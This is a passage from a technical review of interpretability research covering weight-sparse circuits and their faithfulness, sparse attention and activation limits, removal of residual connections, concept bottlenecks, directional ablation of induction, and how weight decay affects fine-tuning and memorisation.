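The circuit predicted a previously unknown failure in the full model, which is stronger evidence than a small circuit with a low loss. The third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable, is only partly explained. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where its value appears, and another later uses that name to find the value. Even in this simple case, the channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

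### Whether an extracted circuit is what the model uses

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The three sparse models had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. On two of three language tasks, all three had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The main result mostly held, and the circuits again looked readable.

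Drori then asked whether the circuits were faithful, meaning that they show how the full model does the task. Four tests gave evidence that they were not.

The first test used a nonsense task. Normally, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she" to match the name. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, then ran the same pruning procedure. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required answer more than 95% of the time. The normal task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense answers were harder to produce, but the procedure had still built a circuit for something the model does not do.

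The second test compared attention patterns. When the full model chooses the pronoun, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still gives the right answer because the remaining value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, but it leaves out the step in which the full model finds the name.

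Pruning also changed what some nodes represented. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Another appeared to detect questions after pruning, but its activation in the full model did not predict whether a sentence was a question. Labels based on the pruned circuit would therefore be wrong about what these nodes do in the full model.

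The fourth test used a kind of prompt that was absent during pruning. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. Every prompt used in pruning contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it could not have been using the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, because they used the second rule.

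The normalisation step before the output, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, may cause part of the problem. Pruning leaves a smaller vector, so the step amplifies it more and turns a weak signal into a confident answer. When Drori fixed the amplification at the full model's level, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Behaviour on same-gender prompts then improved in one model but worsened in another.

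Drori's pruning method limits what can be concluded. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have needed about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. One commenter on the post reported that mean ablation usually gave the smaller circuits. Another had seen similar problems with other methods and explained that pruning can select removals whose errors happen to cancel. This commenter proposed having an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch back on, so that a circuit passes only if it works in the worst case.

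Drori's results are evidence against the pruning procedure, not against sparse training, as Drori states in the post. Gao and colleagues had also warned that mean ablation is a weak test. Their early circuits did much worse on a stricter test, which replaces each discarded node with values it takes on other, randomly chosen text. Their bracket circuit has separate support because it predicted errors in the full model. The 16-fold difference in circuit size has no such support, and nobody has yet shown whether it holds when circuits are extracted by a more faithful method.

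### Testing one weight at a time

A different test avoids this problem by removing only one weight from the model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a short rule could describe when a given weight matters.

The researchers first set the weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule holds whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

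To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule holds. The recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs:

recovery = 1 − (loss after restoring − original loss) / (loss after removal − original loss)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.010. If restoring it only where the rule holds brings the loss down to 3.001, the recovery is 0.9. The reverse test restores the weight only where the rule does not hold. If this gives a loss of 3.008, the "inverse" is 0.2. The rule's score is the lower of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which here is 0.8.

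A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes rules that hold almost everywhere, because these would repair most of the damage without explaining anything. The strictest version also requires the rule to keep a high average score over ten new text samples, reliably enough to rule out chance.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes the strictest test |
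|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures cover samples of nonzero weights from the MLP layers. The first model comes from Gao and colleagues and the next two from Drori. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which were trained on the same text. The sparse model's rate is about six times higher in that comparison. The gap widens under the strictest test because many of the rules for dense models fit one text sample but failed on others.

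These rates depend on the method. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but never changed the order of the four models. The rules were also simple, mostly checking for particular tokens and rarely looking more than two or three tokens away. A weight that tracks something over a longer span, such as whether a token is inside a string, would fail even if its function were clear, so the true rates may be higher.

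Much is still unexplained, since even in the best model 85% of the sampled weights failed the strictest test. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. For one neuron that responds to numbers, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate rules for its nine incoming weights, several of which distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers. These rules are more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but they do not explain what later layers do with the neuron's output.

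### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

Since large sparse models take too much compute to train, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model with the same number of layers, and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention module and MLP. Each bridge has two small maps, one that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and one that translates them back.

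Training adds three terms to the normal pretraining loss. One rewards accurate translation in both directions. The other two use hybrid runs, which start in the dense model, cross a bridge at some layer and finish in the sparse model, or go the other way. A KL penalty keeps the final probabilities of these runs close to those of the dense model. The sparse model has to do similar work to the dense model at each layer, because either model must be able to continue from the other's intermediate results.

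The researchers tested the bridges between the sparse and dense models by using them to edit the dense model's activations. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark and measured how its value differs between single- and double-quoted strings. They used the bridge to convert this difference into a change in the dense model's activations. On a double-quoted string, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second edit, meant to make the model treat a `return True` line as a `while True` line, raised the probability of a colon, but less sharply.

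Both tests used the same four-layer dense model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The edits show that the translated direction affects the dense model's choice, but not that the dense model reaches that choice through the same steps as the sparse one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents two ways around the inefficiency of sparse training: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models.

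In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated each weight matrix of a finished model as the product of two sparse matrices, without using a separate sparse model. They treated each value passed between the two matrices as a unit that a researcher can switch off. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way and fine-tuned the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million.

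Getting sparse connections from the already trained GPT-2 took 20.6 million tokens, under 1% of the 2.9 billion that the sparse model needed. This count excludes GPT-2's original training text, but the comparison suggests that if a suitable dense model already exists, starting from it takes far less additional training data than training a sparse model from scratch.

On two of four tasks, the methods found circuits of roughly equal quality. On the other two, removing the circuit from the sparse-trained model either barely reduced its performance or improved it, so those circuits were not necessary. These results are weak evidence about the models of Gao and colleagues, because Yan and colleagues set only about 68% of the weights to zero, did not limit activations, and chose circuit parts by estimated effect instead of with learned masks.

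### Limiting activity instead of connections

Neurons can be readable even when the weights are dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active at once. They trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories, varying the width of the MLPs and the number of active neurons. In their main model, each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight with the largest activations stay active for each token.

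The readability test had a language model describe what activates a neuron, then use only that description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866 and a dense model with the same validation loss scored 0.605, so the sparse model's margin over chance was about three and a half times the dense model's. A dense model with the same width as the sparse one scored 0.667, so extra neurons alone explain little of the improvement.

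The model with limited active neurons had eight times as many neurons in each MLP as the dense model with the same loss. Across the 35 models, however, tightening the limit from 64 active neurons to eight required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. This increase is much smaller than the increase in compute that sparse weights require, although the two results come from different models and measures.

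Korznikov and colleagues also extracted circuits for individual predictions. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the full model's probability for "eat". Removing those 11 reduced the probability to a fifth. Of 15 further examples, 14 reached 95% with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. These tests set all other neurons to zero and fitted each circuit to a single prediction, so Drori's warnings apply here too.

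*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of active units only during training. It adds gates to a three-million-parameter model, also trained on children's stories. For each input, the gates score the neurons and attention units and switch off all but the k highest-scoring. The model learns from two losses at once, one computed with the gates active and one without them. Removing the gates after training leaves an ordinary transformer.

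On a task like Drori's, in which the model must work out which person a sentence refers to, the ungated model's circuit had 79 edges and the gated models' circuits had between 30 and 70. A language model's descriptions of neurons also became slightly more accurate. Their average score rose from 0.41 to 0.46 in the one gated model tested. Perplexity rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, an increase of 13 to 22%.

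Ferrao and colleagues measured sparsity with an L1 norm, for which a higher value means less sparsity. Surprisingly, the norm rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76, so measured sparsity fell. They conclude that readability came from neurons specialising, not from overall sparsity.

The experiment shows only that a temporary limit can leave smaller circuits in a model whose final connections are unrestricted. An L1 norm can rise simply because the nonzero values grew. The smaller circuits may also partly reflect weaker models, since the comparison did not match them by loss. The number of edges followed no steady pattern as k changed.

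### The behaviours these studies leave out

All of these experiments measure readability, loss or performance on small prediction tasks. None measured honesty, refusal or goals, and most of the models would show little of these, because they continue Python code or children's stories and had no training in following instructions or declining requests. For the same reason, the experiments do not test the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that sparse connections could favour learned optimisers.

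A readable circuit for quotation marks is also weak evidence that a circuit for honesty would be readable. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out, in a comment on the announcement by Gao and colleagues, that the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves deception, refusal or goal-seeking, which would take less work than explaining everything a large model does. They also accept that capable models may perform some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, however few connections the models have.

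## Cutting links between layers and between tokens

Training with sparse weights restricts individual connections. Other experiments keep every sublayer but remove the identity paths that carry the residual stream, the attention links between tokens, or a few of the stream's directions.

### Removing the identity paths

The identity paths around attention and the MLP are also called skip or residual connections. Babariya trained models from scratch with both paths, one or neither. Leaving out normalisation, the four versions of a layer are:

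| Identity paths kept | Layer | Loss, 10M weights | Loss, 124M weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | h′ = h + Attn(h), h_next = h′ + MLP(h′) | 1.50 | 4.58 |
| Around attention only | h′ = h + Attn(h), h_next = MLP(h′) | 1.58 | 6.04 |
| Around the MLP only | h′ = Attn(h), h_next = h′ + MLP(h′) | 3.35 | 7.57 |
| Neither | h′ = Attn(h), h_next = MLP(h′) | 3.36 | 7.58 |

The smaller models predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time and the larger ones predict web text one token at a time, so the losses are comparable only within a column. For the larger models, the first three losses are averages over five runs and correspond to choosing among about 97, 420 and 1,940 equally likely tokens. The last loss comes from a single run.

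At both model sizes, removing the path around attention did almost as much damage as removing both paths. Removing only the path around the MLP did less damage, and very little in the small model.

Removing attention's path did damage in every run that Babariya reports, but the damage from removing the MLP's path varied widely. In Babariya's first implementation, it was as severe as the damage from removing attention's path, with losses of 3.35 and 7.43 at the two sizes. A later attempt to reproduce the small-model result on different hardware gave 2.29, 3.35 and 2.13, and a controlled set of eight runs then averaged 1.58. Babariya changed several details between implementations and did not establish which one mattered. The intact 124-million model could also have reached a lower loss, since an earlier run of the same design reached 3.26.

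### Why attention depends more on its path

Part of the damage comes from shrinking the gradients that reach the early layers. As a gradient travels backwards, each sublayer multiplies it by that sublayer's derivative. For a sublayer f, the derivative is 1 + f′ with an identity path and f′ without one. If f′ were 0.1, twelve successive sublayers would multiply the gradient by about 3 (1.1¹²) with the paths and by a trillionth (0.1¹²) without them. In Babariya's first implementation, the recorded gradient in the first layer shrank to almost nothing whenever either path was missing. This explains why removing a path can stop a model from learning, but not why attention's path matters more.

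A likely reason is that attention outputs a weighted average over many tokens, while the MLP can pass on each token's content in altered form. An untrained attention head spreads its weight almost evenly. Suppose two neighbouring tokens late in a text have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average over everything before them is about (0.3, 0.3). The identity path adds each token's own vector to that average, giving (1.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.3), which are still easy to tell apart. Without the identity path, both tokens become (0.3, 0.3), and no later layer can recover the difference.

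Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) explain this weakness theoretically in *Always Skip Attention*. They describe self-attention as ill-conditioned, meaning that it preserves some directions of its input far better than others, and argue that it depends on the identity path to compensate. Older convolutional networks performed well without such paths. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?* (Mijoski and Karbevski, 2026) summarises experiments on vision transformers in which, as in Babariya's language models, attention fails to train without its identity path, while the MLP degrades gradually.

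Babariya tested a different idea, that models without the MLP's path recover because attention can still move information between tokens. Babariya limited attention in these models to a window of k previous characters. With k = 0, the loss was 2.49, the same as when Babariya replaced attention with a module of equal size that cannot move information between tokens. The loss fell to 1.57 with k = 1, was lowest at 1.52 with k = 4, and was 1.56 with k = 64. The models therefore needed some communication between tokens, but one previous character per layer provided nearly all of the benefit.

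This does not explain the asymmetry, as Babariya acknowledges. An intact model would presumably also do badly if it could read only the current character, and Babariya did not run that comparison. The results do show that removing the path around attention does severe damage. The model without that path had full context but scored 3.35, worse than the 2.49 of a model limited to the current character, so it failed to make good use even of the character just before the one it was predicting.

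### Training without identity paths

Babariya's losses measure how much removing the paths harms performance under an ordinary training recipe. Other recipes reduce that harm. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports that a standard transformer without identity paths cannot be trained, as its training loss stays near 7.5, but that modifying the attention makes training possible. Putting back a rescaled identity path was one way to match a standard transformer in the same number of steps.

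*Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023), by He and Hofmann, removed the path around attention and compensated with a form of regularisation. The method splits the value matrix, and likewise the output matrix, into a fixed part and a trainable part:

W = W_init + β × ΔW

W_init is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates vectors without shrinking them, and ΔW starts at zero. A small β keeps the weights close to their starting values, so the matrices continue to pass information through largely intact. This constraint restored much of the training speed lost with the missing connection, and further changes recovered the rest.

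Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Skip*, also started from better initial weights. They analysed the derivatives of a layer without identity paths and designed an initialisation that restores the stability these paths normally provide. However, Mijoski and Karbevski describe the trained models as vision transformers, so *Cutting the Skip* does not establish that a language model can avoid the drawbacks of removing these paths.

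Follow-up work suggests that removing residual connections still has a drawback. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) combines orthogonal initial weights with a more elaborate optimiser and adjusts how sharply attention focuses at each depth. The resulting models develop fewer extreme activations, which makes them easier to quantise (store with fewer bits per number). But the paper reports a trade-off between accuracy and compressibility compared with standard transformers.

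A model trained without the paths also computes something different. Mijoski and Karbevski proved that, for the MLP designs used in current frontier models, an MLP without its identity path cannot exactly reproduce x + MLP(x) at the same width. When x is small, shrinking it by a factor of 100 shrinks the identity term by 100 but the output of these MLPs by about 10,000, so no such MLP can supply the missing x. For two older designs, an exact match is possible only for a vanishingly small set of weights, although adding as many neurons as the residual stream has entries is generally enough. The proofs cover only MLPs without constant offsets, and they address exact equality, whereas two networks can compute different functions and still predict text equally well.

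### Removing attention links from a trained model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed links between tokens but left the identity paths alone. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and OLMo-7B with seven billion. A later version of the paper is titled *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*.

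Ordinary attention cannot close a link completely, because it gives every permitted token a positive weight, however small. Draye and colleagues therefore added a gate to each link. If s is the match between one token's query and another's key, the gate is open with probability

1 / (1 + e^−s)

A match of 2 gives an 88% probability that the gate is open, and a match of −6 gives 0.25%. A closed gate multiplies the copied value by exactly zero, which is why the method is called hard attention. The sum of the probabilities is the expected number of open links, which training can use as a smooth L0 penalty.

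Most penalties have a fixed strength, and the experimenter finds out afterwards how much accuracy they cost. Here the experimenter chooses an acceptable loss τ first, and training minimises

expected number of open links + μ × (loss − τ)

while adjusting μ along the way. If the loss rises above τ, μ increases and training gives priority to accuracy. If the loss falls below τ, μ decreases and training closes more links. Draye and colleagues also found that a KL penalty towards the original model made training more stable.

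GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The target losses were slightly above the original losses, so the loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.24 to 2.29 in OLMo-7B, which raises perplexity by about 2% and 5%. OLMo-7B's benchmark scores changed little.

Both models were trained on short texts, of 64 and 512 tokens, where long-range links matter less. In a preliminary test with longer texts, Draye and colleagues fine-tuned dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B with a window of 8,192 tokens. The two versions had almost the same accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a long document (0.918 and 0.919) and at retrieving a passkey (0.925 and 0.922).

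Circuits also became smaller. Draye and colleagues ranked components by their effect on a task and counted how many it took to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a copying task, GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads before the change and nine afterwards. On tasks such as identifying who receives an object, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

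The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in circuit links. A model with so few open links will almost automatically have fewer links in its circuits, but the penalty does not directly limit the number of heads.

The smaller circuits describe the new model better than the old one. On two tasks, only 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same in GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning. The open links in each sparse head overlapped with the strongest links in the original head by 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues accept this because they aimed to reorganise the computation, not preserve the original circuit. But to use the sparse model to explain the original, researchers would need separate evidence that the two work in the same way.

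### Why token links cost less than identity paths

When an attention link is cut, the receiving token keeps its own vector and may still get the missing information through another head or a later layer. Removing an identity path affects every token in every layer, and nothing else in the network passes the residual stream on unchanged.

Even a small percentage of links can be enough to be useful. Causal attention links each token only to itself and earlier tokens, which allows 2,080 links per head in a 64-token text. If the reported 0.22% refers to these, each head keeps four or five. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so each token would still have about ten open links on average across the model.

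Many of the closed links probably carried little information. The weights in ordinary attention must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight on some token. In the original GPT-2, a large share went to the marker at the start of the text. That share fell to almost zero in the later layers of the sparse version, because a head could close its gates instead.

Babariya's experiments with attention windows support the view that many links between tokens are dispensable, at least for predicting Shakespeare's text character by character. Among models without the MLP's identity path, those that could attend to only four previous characters per layer did slightly better than those that could attend to all the available text. This held even though the window was fixed in advance and the models were trained from scratch.

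However, the two sets of losses measure different things. Draye and colleagues started with trained models, used further training to determine which links to close for each input, and held the loss near a target. Their method therefore set the small increase in loss in advance, and their finding is how many links they could close within that limit. Babariya removed whole paths from the start of training and measured the resulting loss. For a closer comparison, one could gradually weaken an identity path in a trained model and stop at the same increase in loss.

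### Closing an uninterpreted channel to the output

A restriction can also apply at a single point. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a model from the company Guide Labs with a concept module between its last layer and its output. The model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. The module splits the final vector h into three parts:

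h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known part combines directions for 33,732 concepts that have human-readable labels. The unknown part uses about 101,000 more directions that the model learns without labels. The remainder is whatever these two parts do not reproduce, so the three parts always add up to exactly h.

Madsen and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version without the remainder, so that everything had to reach the output as a known or unknown concept. Its validation loss was higher throughout training than that of the model with the remainder. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, levelled off near 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the other model. Random guessing would score 0.25, so the restricted model's margin over chance was about 55% of the other model's.

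The harm may come partly from how narrow the remaining channels were. To save parameters, the module passes the unknown part of the 2,304-entry vector through only 256 numbers. When Madsen and colleagues used a full-size unknown part and left the remainder in place, the contribution of concepts to the prediction rose from about 0.80 to 0.90. This suggests the remainder was partly making up for the compression. They deleted the remainder only in the narrow version, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from forcing everything through concepts and how much from the smaller channel.

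The final eight-billion-parameter model includes the remainder. With it, the concept module reduced efficiency only slightly, and the loss did not grow across a thousandfold range of training compute. But because of the remainder, the labelled concepts do not fully account for the model's output.

### Deleting two directions from the residual stream

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tried a more selective cut, aimed only at induction. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Wang looked for a few directions in the residual stream that induction depends on.

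The search begins with the model's weights. If one component writes to the stream through a matrix W and a later one reads it through a matrix R, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The coupling is zero if the reader is insensitive to everything the writer adds, and it is high if both concentrate on the same directions. Wang combined the couplings of all the attention heads and of the matrices at the model's input and output, and found the ten directions that they share most strongly. From these, Wang chose the two that carry the most information about a token's position relative to its identity, because induction depends on position. The deletion removes the part of every residual vector that lies along these two directions, at the input of each layer and before the output.

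To measure induction, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so any improvement on the copy must come from the repetition. GPT-2's loss fell from 12.56 on the original tokens to 0.25 on the copy. After the deletion, it fell only from 12.84 to 11.89, so the deletion removed 92% of the improvement. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the deletion removed 82 to 96% of the improvement, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%.

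By this measure the cut worked, but it was not selective. It also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.3 to 3.4 in the three GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 in the three from the Pythia family. Wang's experiments on attention heads show that GPT-2 can lose induction at a much lower cost:

| Model and cut | Induction removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two chosen directions | 92.3% | 1.6 |
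| GPT-2, two random directions | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| GPT-2, group of 30 heads | 94.7% | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.09 |
| Pythia-6.9B, two chosen directions | 89.5% | 8.6 |

Wang identified the group of 30 heads from their couplings and replaced each head's output with its average. This removed slightly more induction than the intervention that raised loss by 1.6, but it raised loss by only 0.51. Ordinary text contains repetition, so a model without induction should predict it somewhat less well, but the missing induction cannot explain most of the 1.6 rise. In Pythia-6.9B, loss rose by 8.6, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000 and leaves a model that can hardly predict text at all. The random directions are also a weak control because they did far less damage overall.

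The head experiments also show that an ability can survive when its most obvious parts are removed. In GPT-2, freezing the five heads that most clearly perform induction removed just over 60% of the ability. In two larger GPT-2 models, freezing the corresponding five heads removed less than 5%, while freezing larger groups that contained most or all of them removed over 90%.

Copying is the only specific behaviour that any of these researchers tried to remove, and Wang measured it through the loss on artificial text. Babariya measured only loss and training diagnostics, while Draye and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues also ran benchmarks and measured interpretability. None of them tested whether cutting these links changes refusal, honesty or sycophancy. The KL penalty that Draye and colleagues used gives little assurance about the model's behaviour on prompts very different from their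 training text.

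## Varying the strength of regularisation during pretraining

Weight decay is controlled by a single number that applies to nearly every weight in the model, whereas cutting links requires choosing which ones to cut. Many published pretraining runs set weight decay to 0.1, largely by convention. Several research groups have trained models that differ only in this value, and their comparisons provide the most direct evidence of what more regularisation does to a language model.

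### How weight decay fades old updates

AdamW, the optimiser behind most of these models, changes each weight at every training step by this rule:

new weight = (1 − γλ) × old weight − γ × g

Here γ is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and g is the gradient, averaged over recent steps and rescaled by its typical size. The last term moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The factor (1 − γλ) shrinks the weight's previous value.

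With a learning rate γ of 0.0003 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the weight. An update made today still contributes about 37% of its original size after 33,000 steps, and about 1% after 153,000. With a decay of 1.0, it reaches those levels after about 3,300 and 15,000 steps. Decay therefore affects how long past updates continue to influence the weights, and the product γλ matters more than λ alone. A decay of 0.5 in one run can be weaker than 0.2 in another with a higher learning rate.

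Learning rates usually fall during training, so late updates fade more slowly than early ones. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) accounted for this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by multiplying together the shrinking factors of all the steps after a given update. They estimate that updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training run had faded to nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, they estimate that the same is true of the first 10%, if its developers used a weight decay of 0.1.

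The models did not necessarily lose everything they learned in those periods. Later text repeats the same grammar and most of the same facts. Early updates also influenced later training, and that influence remains after their direct contribution has gone.

### The best value depends on what follows pretraining

Han and colleagues studied how weight decay affects plasticity, which is how well a pretrained model learns new tasks in later training. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, each on a single pass through its text, and changed only the decay within each group. They tested the widest range on the two smallest Llama models, using ten values from 0 to 10. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of problems with worked solutions, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension.

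Most groups trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes best use of a fixed compute budget. One trained on 140, which is closer to current practice, since developers now often train small models on far more than 20.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
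| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

These are the best of the values tried, which numbered only three for the 4B model (0, 0.1 and 1.0) and four for the last group (0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0). Values below 0.1 hardly affected the pretraining loss, while a value of 10 made it much worse.

The group with 140 tokens per parameter is the most informative, because the model with the lowest pretraining loss did worst after fine-tuning on the reasoning problems. Validation loss was 2.609 at a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, so the stronger settings raised perplexity by about 1% and 10%. After fine-tuning, however, both of the more heavily regularised models did noticeably better than the one trained at 0.1.

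Before fine-tuning, though, stronger decay lowered average accuracy on five tests of common sense and simple science, from 0.61 at a decay of 0.1 to 0.60 at 0.3 and 0.56 at 1.0. Guessing would score about 0.35, so the model with a decay of 1.0 kept around 80% of the margin over chance that the model with a decay of 0.1 had. At 20 tokens per parameter, accuracy stayed level or rose by a point with stronger decay.

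The benefit to fine-tuning held across a range of settings. Han and colleagues pretrained nine more OLMo models, combining three learning rates with three weight decay values, and higher decay gave better fine-tuned models at each learning rate. They also fine-tuned four models in 27 different ways on each of two mathematics datasets, with the same result. However, these findings cover only models of up to 4 billion parameters. The best decay value also fell as training grew longer, and it may fall further in models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

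### How a model with a worse loss can end up better

Some of what a model learns in pretraining is useful for almost any task, and some is specific to the pretraining data, such as the exact wording of common web pages. Both lower pretraining loss, so a model with a slightly higher loss may still have learned more of what a fine-tuning task requires, or may store it in a form that is easier to adjust.

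Han and colleagues looked for such differences inside the models and found three.

The first is in how the models represent the meaning of a text. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the residual stream at the last token of each text, either to tell positive film reviews from negative ones or to sort news articles into four topics. A linear classifier can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, so it succeeds only if the model has already separated the categories in a simple way. Accuracy generally rose with weight decay, in every layer and in all five groups of models. Models that scored higher on this test also tended to do better after fine-tuning.

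The second is the lower rank of the attention matrices under strong decay. Han and colleagues measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. If the values are 5, 3, 1, 0.9 and 0.1, four of the five are needed, so the rank is 0.8. In the Llama models, the rank of the value-output product collapsed above a decay of 1.0, and performance fell sharply at the same point. Lower rank therefore went with better models only up to a point.

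The third difference is the gap between validation loss and the finished model's average loss on its own training text. A large gap means the model has learned details of that text that do not help it predict new text. In the OLMo models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap narrowed steadily as decay increased.

Any of these could explain the improved learning, but the experiments show only that they occur together. Changing the decay changes all three, and Han and colleagues found no way to change one while holding the others constant.

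Smaller weights are unlikely to fully explain why more strongly decayed models do better after fine-tuning. AdamW's steps have about the same size whether a weight is large or small, so they change a small weight by a larger proportion, and a heavily decayed model might therefore change more during fine-tuning. If this were the full explanation, a higher fine-tuning learning rate should let the other models perform as well. The researchers tried three rates, the highest six times the lowest, and more strongly decayed models still did better when each model used its own best settings.

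### The safety fine-tuning test

One of the fine-tuning tasks concerned behaviour. Han and colleagues trained the models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 examples of safe responses to unsafe requests. They then gave the models 100 harmful prompts, and a separate model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 4 (most harmful). They report that pretraining with a decay above 0.1 improved results on this task too, but they show the scores only in plots and do not say how large the improvement was.

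This is weak evidence that decay makes a model safer. The test included no harmless prompts, so the models may also have refused more of those. It also measured behaviour straight after safety training. Han and colleagues found on other tasks that the models which learned best sometimes lost more of their earlier ability during fine-tuning. If the same applies to safety training, a model that more readily learns to refuse might also lose that behaviour more readily during later fine-tuning.

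### What decay does to memorised text

A model whose memory fades faster should forget individual documents. Bordt and colleagues tested this by adding questions from seven benchmarks to the training text of a 124-million-parameter model. They inserted some questions up to 144 times, all within one stretch of 2.5 billion tokens. At first the model did far better on the added questions than on similar ones it had not seen. After 12.5 billion tokens of new text, the advantage had disappeared, even for the questions it had seen 144 times.

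To isolate the effect of weight decay, the researchers continued training the model from just after it had seen the questions, using four different decay values. The advantage from having seen the questions faded faster at higher decay. The run at a decay of 0.1 lasted 62,500 steps, while the run at the strongest setting needed only 120. In every run, the model forgot faster than the shrinking of old updates alone would predict.

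Weight decay speeds up forgetting, but new training text also overwrites what the model memorised earlier. The model forgot to some extent even without weight decay. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text, forgetting stopped before it was complete.

The effect also appears in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues added questions from four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, repeating each question four times. This raised the model's accuracy on those questions by an average of 17 percentage points. Another 25,000 steps of ordinary training removed 87% of that gain. They caution that unusual strings, such as a person's private details, may behave differently from benchmark questions.

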